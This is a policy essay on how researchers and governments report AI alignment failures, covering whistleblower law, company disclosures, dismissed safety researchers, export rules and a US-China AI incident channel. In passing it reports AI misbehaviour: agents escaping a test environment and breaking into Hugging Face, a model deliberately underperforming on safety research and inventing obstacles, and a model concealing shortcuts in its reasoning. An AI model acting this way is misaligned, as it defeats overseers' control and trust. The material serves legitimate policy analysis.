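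Arias said the men were not whistleblowers, and Henderson had said the same of himself. Arias's remark was partly about the definition of the term. International organisations generally define it more narrowly than everyday usage does, because the definition determines whom they must protect.

The UN Secretariat's policy, revised in 2017, is a useful comparison, although it does not bind the OPCW. It mainly protects people who report misconduct through approved internal channels. If managers retaliate, the UN's ethics office can refer the case for investigation and recommend remedies such as reinstatement. The policy protects someone who goes outside the organisation only if several conditions are all met.

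1. The disclosure is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantial damage to the organisation's work, or a breach of national or international law.
2. The person cannot use internal channels, because of likely retaliation or destruction of evidence, or has already done so and heard nothing in writing about the report's status for six months.
3. The person accepts no payment or other benefit for the disclosure.

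Whelan might have had an arguable case under such a policy. He had written to the Director-General about six months before he went to Brussels, and the one reply did not address his complaint. But he would have had to show that leaving out the toxicologists was misconduct rather than a scientific judgment, and that going public was necessary. Henderson's case looks weaker because he gave documents to the professors, against his team leader's instructions, while the mission was still at work.

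Staff elsewhere have also found these definitions hard to satisfy. Francesco Zambon, an official of the World Health Organization (WHO), alleged that he was demoted and isolated after WHO withdrew a report within 24 hours of publishing it. WHO's appeal board thought he was probably entitled to whistleblower protection, but WHO did not grant it, and the ILO tribunal did not overturn that decision. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* says the case casts doubt on the fairness of internal justice in the UN system. A judgment of the UN Dispute Tribunal (2023) describes another case, in which a senior official told a UN employee that she would breach her obligations if she spoke to anyone outside about her complaints of possible misconduct.

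The Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that reviews UN organisations, examined their whistleblower policies in 2018 and surveyed staff. Fear of retaliation was among the main reasons people gave for not reporting misconduct. The review did not cover the OPCW, which is not a UN agency, and the survey did not measure how often managers retaliate. Even so, written policies evidently do not reassure all the staff they are meant to protect.

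Such policies also poorly fit disputes like the one over Douma, because they cover misconduct, and Henderson and Whelan's disagreement with their managers was largely about how to interpret evidence. Researchers arguing over whether a model had deceived its testers would probably have the same problem. A joint laboratory could give them the right to attach a signed dissent to any finding, and require the director to answer it in writing within a fixed time. Both governments would receive the dissent and the answer together, with dangerous technical details removed. A rival could still quote the dissent selectively, but the laboratory would already have replied.

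## AI companies today: safety reports under national competition

Most of the people who find alignment failures today work for private companies in the United States or China. Unlike OPCW inspectors, they don't have to present their findings to a council of rival states. But foreign competitors can read anything their employers publish, and each country's law affects whom they may tell.

### What companies admit

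In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has since described other cases of misbehaving agents, 19 of them by 16 October, according to Fortune.

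A Chinese engineer who reads these accounts learns something about what OpenAI's unreleased models can do and how well the company contains them. OpenAI has also revealed that it cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

In November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about a fault closer to deception. Staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. Researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16 percent in the others. An earlier model showed almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly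 missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) discloses that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem, during one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Chinese developers can use this warning as easily as American ones to avoid the same fault, and it doesn't show them how to build a stronger model. The disclosure resembles the United States' sharing of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, except that Google also had to admit its own error.

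Companies have been less open about incidents that hurt outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

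This fits the prediction that managers admit faults more readily once outsiders know. However, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, in which case it had nothing to disclose earlier.

The Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is several times the number of cases OpenAI had published by mid-October, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Members of Congress have made similar complaints. Representative Casar's office wrote that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that the company may have limited an independent audit of the attack.

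OpenAI could reasonably leave such logs out of a public letter, because they may show step by step how to break into other companies' systems. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold them from a state's chief law officer, who can keep evidence confidential.

Outside reviewers can check evidence that a company leaves out of its public safety reports. In October 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that were not in the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the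 public evidence suggested.

A company can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what the monitoring misses would help anyone trying to evade it. But here the omissions also made the company look safer than it was, and the public found out only because METR had seen the full version. Readers have more reason to trust a report with omissions if someone independent has read the full version.

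### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR had also investigated the Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI's request. Its technical contact at the company was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people. The Wall Street Journal named them as Korbak; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

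OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources alleged the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. When Forlini asked about the reasons, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not publicly said which rules each researcher allegedly broke, or how.

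Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and in separate posts online.

Korbak wrote that the company told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and Korbak did his best to follow them as they stood.

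Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been trying to get competing companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Developers catch some misbehaviour by reading what a model writes as it works, and newer designs may make this harder. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

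Wang, by contrast, said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but was still receiving the messages. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter also denies that any of them leaked a story about the readability of the Astra model's reasoning to The Information, a technology news site, and says the article undermined their work.

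The three people's jobs, the date of the firings and both sides' public statements are well documented. The policies that OpenAI says they broke are not public, and neither is the material they shared. Only the three have described what managers told them.

OpenAI had tolerated a lot of public criticism, which counts in its favour. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. If the company had wanted to punish people for speaking out, it could have punished hundreds of others.

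But OpenAI could tolerate public opinions and still punish people for giving auditors too much information, because an auditor may learn secrets that an opinion posted online wouldn't reveal. The timing also looks bad. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and in the week of the firings OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with an outside auditor.

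The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI retaliated against the three or enforced a reasonable rule. Either way, their former colleagues have seen the company's contact with METR lose his job without a public explanation. Korbak and colleagues wrote that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is", and asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Researchers who don't know what they may share will probably tell an auditor less than the rules allow.

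Nobody has suggested that any of the information went to a foreign government. METR is American, and OpenAI had invited it in. A researcher who discussed a fault with colleagues in Beijing could expect to be treated much less leniently.

### Earlier cases at OpenAI

An earlier dismissal did involve rivalry with foreign governments. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking (Fortune, 2024). He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. The company reprimanded him. He said it later fired him over a document on safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive.

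The blogger thezvi, summarizing the interview in *OpenAI #8*, cautions that this is only one side of the story. He adds that Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI has said the security concerns did not lead to his departure.

Aschenbrenner's warning could hardly have helped a rival, since he wanted the company to guard its secrets more closely. If his account is right, even a report that serves the national interest can get its author into trouble when it embarrasses managers in front of the board.

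People have also kept quiet to avoid losing money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the promise.

The most sought-after researchers can be bolder than contractors and junior staff, who have far less bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and staff who have pushed OpenAI towards accepting regulation. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

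The October firings evidently did not silence everyone. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Outsiders can't test these fears because the models are unreleased. American law gives little protection to staff who take such concerns to the press.

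### Who may report what, and to whom

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the most important law for American AI companies because so many of them are based in the state. Congress has been considering an AI Whistleblower Protection Act since May 2025. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, and a colleague proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 to cover breaches of the AI Act.

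| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | All employees for breaches of the law; only certain safety staff for catastrophic risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants, and relatives or colleagues who could suffer reprisals |
| For reporting what | Breaches of the law, or a danger arising from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger the company has not dealt with properly | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
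| To whom | Managers with authority, the state Attorney General, federal authorities | Managers with authority, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies and, in some cases, the public |

SB 53 gives only limited protection to people who report a danger that breaks no law. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the danger must be a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents are protected when they report such a risk, and it is unclear how many people that includes.

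The law does mention something very like an alignment failure. Developers must tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has failed to tell the state can report it. But the requirement doesn't apply if the deception happened in a test designed to bring it out, which is where researchers are most likely to see it.

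San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with laws on aviation, cars and railways and concluded that SB 53 protects fewer people, and only after harm has occurred. LawAI reads the law more generously, and its reading seems closer to the text, since safety staff can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt. Both agree that the law excludes contractors.

SB 53's rules on internal reporting are better. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief the board every quarter. Similar rules would have helped Whelan, who waited months for the head of the OPCW to answer his letter. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

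The federal bill would cover more dangers and more people. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) praise much of the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but identify several gaps. (Koch, a co-author of both this analysis and the article by Sayidali and colleagues, runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.) The bill would let a company defend itself by arguing that it had responded "appropriately" to the danger, but does not define "appropriately". It also leaves out breaches of state law, so it would not protect someone for reporting a violation of SB 53.

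It doesn't protect employees of outside evaluators such as METR either, because they don't work for the company they are testing. A company could stop cooperating with an evaluator whose staff reported something inconvenient.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects an employee who talks to such an evaluator. METR is not a government agency, and it has no authority over OpenAI's staff. Korbak and Balesni might therefore have no claim under either for what they told outside organisations, even if everything in their letter is true. They would have had a stronger claim if they had gone to the Attorney General.

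The federal bill forbids companies to dismiss or harass a whistleblower, but its most serious gap for foreign researchers is that it does not mention immigration status. Someone on an H-1B work visa normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A court might order the company to reinstate a Chinese or Indian researcher a year or two later, after the researcher had left the United States.

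European law covers more people and more reporting channels. Under the directive, a worker who has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true can report to the employer or go straight to the authorities. The worker can go public if the authorities have not taken appropriate action, generally within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office also opened a channel for people who work with AI developers to report suspected breaches anonymously.

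This channel gives a foreign government a lawful way to learn what happens inside American and Chinese companies. An engineer at an American company's office in Paris could use it to report that the company had hidden a serious incident, and French law would protect the engineer's job. The directive probably would not protect a colleague in San Francisco who sent the same message.

However, the EU's protection depends on a breach of EU law, and an alignment failure isn't necessarily one. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, or to systems exclusively for military use. A researcher who found a fault in an unreleased model might have to argue that it broke one of the act's special rules for the most powerful models.

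### Trade secrets and classified work

Nearly everything in a detailed alignment report is likely to be a trade secret. Companies argued this while California was drafting SB 53, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that they worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly. In the first week of September 2025, legislators narrowed the protection from almost anyone who worked with a developer to certain employees.

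The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives some immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity therefore doesn't cover a researcher who reports a dangerous model that breaks no law, or one who tells a foreign official. The EU directive allows people to disclose trade secrets if they meet its other conditions.

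Disclosure to a foreign government can also lead to prosecution. Under the US Economic Espionage Act, someone who steals a trade secret knowing or intending that it will benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. A researcher who sent Beijing an honest warning about a fault probably wouldn't have a spy's intent, but prosecutors might argue that the researcher knew the warning would be useful to China, and few people would want to risk a trial.

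Classified work is even more restricted. Someone on a secret government project can generally take a concern to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but may commit a crime by telling a reporter, an outside evaluator or a colleague without clearance. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from lawful federal activity. San Francisco Public Press notes that the Defense Department had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before the law passed. In Europe, the directive does not change the rules on classified information.

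### When talking to a colleague is an export

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the next office can count as exporting it to the country where the colleague most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen through an email, a conversation or a look at a screen.

The rule requires a licence only if three conditions are met.

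1. The listener is a foreign person. US citizens, green-card holders and refugees with asylum don't count, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can hear what a Chinese citizen on a work visa may not.
2. The information is technology or source code that the regulations cover. They leave out anything already published, and research whose results the researchers are free to publish.
3. The regulations require a licence to send that technology to the listener's country.

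Ordinary alignment research usually fails the second test, the third, or both. The control lists name particular technologies, such as certain hacking tools and the technology for making advanced chips, but not most machine-learning code. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most powerful closed models. That May it announced that it would rescind the rule containing this control and would not enforce it in the meantime. A statement that a model had switched off its monitoring in four test runs out of fifty would therefore rarely need a licence. A report might need one if it included the design of an advanced chip or helped a foreign army or weapons programme. Separate, stricter rules cover technology designed for military use.

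Export controls on technology for intrusion software don't apply when people share a vulnerability with those responsible for fixing it, or exchange information needed to respond to a cyberattack. Security researchers had complained that without such an exception they would need licences to warn foreign colleagues about flaws. There is no equivalent exception for alignment failures, mostly because few controls have covered them. If Congress or the Commerce Department puts frontier models back under export controls, a similar exception would let an American researcher warn a Chinese colleague who was repairing the same model without needing a licence.

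Published information falls outside the regulations, so a company may publish a technical finding without a licence, but an employee who describes the same finding to one foreign colleague before publication may need one. If a fault is safe to publish, publishing it is therefore the legally simplest way to tell a rival.

Researchers may still say less than the law allows, because wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and an engineer who has just found a strange result is unlikely to know which control list applies. A joint laboratory could have lawyers pre-approve a standard form for limited reports, so that nobody has to work this out during an emergency.

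### Secrecy and reporting in China

China also controls what its researchers can tell foreigners, partly by controlling their travel. Its state-secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave those jobs. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data that are not formally secret but relate to national security and interests. A researcher cannot easily know in advance whether a report on a leading Chinese model would fall into this category.

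Chinese authorities have also given less formal instructions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, because officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that the AI company DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Some Chinese researchers may therefore be unable to attend conferences abroad, where an American researcher can at least meet foreign colleagues and decide what to say.

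Chinese law protects some people who report dangers, as long as they report to the authorities. The work safety law forbids employers to dismiss employees or cut their pay for reporting safety problems at work. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system of "whistleblowers" and inside informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. These measures were not written for AI, and they give no right to tell the public or anyone abroad.

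Practice can fall short of these promises. At the end of 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors in a private online group about a dangerous new illness. Police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. They withdrew the reprimand in March 2020 after an official inquiry, but he had already died of Covid-19.

China's rules on software flaws are the closest thing it has to a law on sharing alignment failures. Since September 2021, companies have had two days to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Anyone who finds an unpublished flaw may tell the product's maker, even if the maker is foreign, but no other foreign organisation or individual. The rules would probably cover a flaw in a model's monitoring software, but it is less clear whether a model's tendency to deceive its testers would count as a product flaw.

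The ministry soon showed that it expected companies to report flaws to it early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. This was normal practice and allowed the foundation to prepare a fix. The following month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly.

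The engineer had reported a real fault to the people who could fix it, and they fixed it. The penalty fell on the company and was fairly mild, but other Chinese companies could see that they should tell their own government promptly. In a joint laboratory with an American director, a Chinese secondee who reported a fault only to the director might likewise get the model repaired and still be in trouble at home.

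American and Chinese law each protect some reports that researchers make to their own managers and government, but neither clearly protects a researcher who warns the other government directly. Researchers are therefore safest if they warn their own government first. The warning then reaches the other country only if officials decide to pass it on, for instance through the incident channel agreed in September 2026.

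## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a line for their governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The line could spare researchers the risk of warning a foreign government themselves, if news of an incident reaches officials willing to pass it on.

### What the leaders agreed in Washington

The talks resulted from Trump's visit to Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry then announced an official dialogue on AI, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

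*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent focused on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats.

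The White House published the results late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. Beijing published a nearly identical version the next day, in the foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the State Council used the same words as the ministry.

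| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and wants American documents to use "super intelligence" instead. The White House said Xi had agreed to the term, but the Chinese government kept using "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, a definition that would exclude most incidents so far. Trump evidently means AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless.

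The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. This plan is separate from the item on AI, which suggests that Beijing doesn't see the incident channel as a military line.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries had agreed to establish. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that it would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. He also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against "illusions" about their differences. Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued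 efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), a Chinese state media report on the speech, mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That report does not mention the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

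EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump spoke against global rules. The US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on AI chips that same week, and in his CNBC interview Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. The presidents met anyway, so the talks can evidently survive some hostility. Their next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

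### What the agreement leaves open

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted after the Washington summit that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Bessent's speech reduced this uncertainty only slightly. The phrase "serious incidents involving its models" could cover a model that deceives its testers inside a laboratory. The earlier American proposal was about threats to national security and probably would not cover such a case.

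The governments have not announced who will staff the line either. So far the Treasury has led for the United States, and China's commerce ministry has said that follow-up work will continue within the trade consultations. It helps that these officials already meet often, but they also bargain over tariffs, so either side could easily treat the channel as another concession to trade. A trade negotiator who receives a warning overnight may also not understand it.

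The published texts also don't commit the receiving government to anything. It doesn't have to reply, warn its own companies, or keep the message out of its newspapers, and it hasn't ruled out citing the warning later as a reason for sanctions.

### A proposal for a narrow, civilian line

Before the Washington summit, Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worked out what a US-China channel for AI incidents might look like. Their recommendations are provisional but much more detailed than anything either government has published.

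They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused, endangering life or property in a way that needs an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include a non-state group stealing a leading model's weights and a compromised system attacking essential services in several countries. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

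Participation in the channel would be voluntary, and neither side would make enforceable commitments. The two governments would use it to exchange technical facts about an incident, and would deal with blame, intelligence and wider arguments about AI through other channels. They would also use it for routine exchanges, to keep it working and to help the staff at each end get to know each other.

Karson and Koh propose three levels of use to govern when and how each side uses the channel. They draw on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. A note about a common weakness would presumably be less urgent than news of an attack in progress. A shared template would help officials describe each case in the same terms.

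Civilian agencies would run the line, because governments tend to cut off military contacts early in a dispute. On the American side, the State Department might lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry might lead, with technical help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and assesses models before release. The Cyberspace Administration could instead lead, which would put the technical experts closer to the line.

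For alignment failures, the definition of an incident matters more than the choice of agencies. Karson and Koh's definition would not cover OpenAI's discovery that its GPT-6 Astra model was quietly doing worse work on safety research, because nobody's life or property was in immediate danger. A more capable model that did the same could be very dangerous, and the best time to tell a rival with a similar model would be before anything went wrong. The routine exchanges could cover such findings, but only if both governments want them to.

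There is still a good reason for the narrow definition: if every odd test result counted, companies would object and the staff would get more notices than they could handle. It might be more realistic to start with emergencies and add serious laboratory findings once the channel has worked for a while. Karson and Koh want the channel to be open to such changes.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries, but neither has a good record in a crisis.

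In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the hotline went unanswered both times. They add that calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice, and that China left the link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

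The defence link's forty-eight-hour wait for a call is far too slow for AI incidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were at work for about two and a half days, so a call arranged under the link's rules would have started when the attack was nearly over.

The unanswered calls are a more serious problem that better equipment would not have solved, since China had a working line and chose not to use it. In 1999 the United States was in much the same position as a government whose AI has escaped. It had done the damage and wanted to explain that this was a mistake. Chinese leaders did not believe that, and taking the call might have looked like accepting the explanation.

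Karson and Koh try to avoid this by keeping clearly hostile acts off the channel. But at first nobody may know whether an act is hostile. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would see an attack from the United States. The channel would then be most useful, but also under the most strain. Routine contact between technical staff might help. An engineer in Beijing who had dealt with the same American colleague every month could at least ask what was going on, if their superiors allowed it.

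### The nuclear risk reduction centres

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a nuclear risk reduction centre in each capital, giving them a way to communicate that does not depend on calls between leaders. Staff are on duty day and night and send each other written notices in agreed formats, for example before a missile test. Most of the notices are routine. The American centre belongs to the State Department and has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest copying this structure. In an AI version, the deputy would come from CAISI.

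The centres have stayed in operation through periods of poor relations. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use them for cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the United States reportedly used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it stopped sending the notifications required by that treaty but said it would still announce missile launches under a 1988 agreement. This suggests that a narrow, routine exchange can continue through a dispute that ends more ambitious cooperation.

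The AI channel would be weaker than missile-launch notification in two respects. Treaties require notice of missile launches, and satellites can detect a launch that the other side failed to announce, whereas an AI warning would be voluntary and a rival usually couldn't tell that one was missing. Governments also control their own missiles and know when they are about to fire one, but most frontier models belong to companies, which may not tell their government about an incident.

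### The path of a warning

Suppose a researcher at an American company discovers that a model can escape its test environment by a method that would probably work for Chinese models too. At least five people or groups would have to decide to pass the warning on before it reached the Chinese government, which would then have to take it seriously.

| Who decides | What could stop the warning |
|---|---|
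| The researcher | Doubts about the finding, or fear of losing a job or visa |
| The researcher's manager | A deadline, or a belief that the test was faulty |
| Executives and lawyers | Trade secrets, lawsuits, bad publicity |
| The agency that receives the report | Too little expertise to see its importance, or a wish to keep the flaw for its own spies |
| Political leaders | Fear of looking weak or helping a competitor |
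| The rival government | Refusal to answer, or suspicion of a trick |

Even conscientious people would lose many warnings along this path. If each of the first five people independently passed on 80% of the warnings they received, only about a third would reach the rival government (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are invented, and a dramatic incident would get through more often than a puzzling test result, but they illustrate why a hotline, which improves only the last step, has a limited effect.

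The American path also has a gap between the company and Washington. California's law requires companies to report incidents to the state, which does not conduct diplomacy with China. Washington might also learn of a fault through CAISI's own testing, since CAISI has agreements to evaluate the main American laboratories' models before release.

China's two-day rule for reporting software flaws might let its government learn of an incident sooner, if the rule covers a model's misbehaviour. But those reports go to the industry ministry, which would have to pass the news to the bodies that Karson and Koh expect to run the channel. Because China controls its researchers' foreign contacts more tightly, a warning that its officials stop is also less likely to get out some other way.

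When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not promptly warn other countries. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others of accidents whose radiation could matter beyond their borders. The Soviet government could not have hidden the accident for long, because wind carried the fallout to Sweden. If an AI model misbehaved in a laboratory, the evidence would be in its logs, and other countries would have no similar way to detect it.

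Sometimes a company does not know that its own agents are behind an attack, as OpenAI says was true at first of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and Beijing had used the channel to ask whether the attack came from the United States, American officials might have asked OpenAI and honestly passed on a wrong answer. When the truth came out, Beijing would probably have thought the officials had lied.

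Karson and Koh acknowledge that both countries have weak systems for reporting AI incidents at home, and that this could cause confusion. They still want to start building a channel now, since that takes time and perfect domestic reporting could take too long to achieve. This seems right, provided that officials on both sides understand "we know of no incident" to mean only that companies have not told them of one. The channel should carry questions as well as warnings, because the victim of an incident may be the first to notice it.

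### Objections and replies

China may demand something in return for taking part, as it has in earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh reply that neither government has much to bargain with if both think they need the channel, and they see signs that both do. Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight of advanced models. Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and China's emergency plan for 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

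The September agreement partly supports their reply. The published lists do not show that either side made a concession in return for the channel, but the same summit produced tariff cuts and Chinese promises to buy coal, so outsiders can't rule out a bargain. The channel will face a harder test when one side is angry. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a government can join it with little commitment and suspend it with few consequences to show displeasure.

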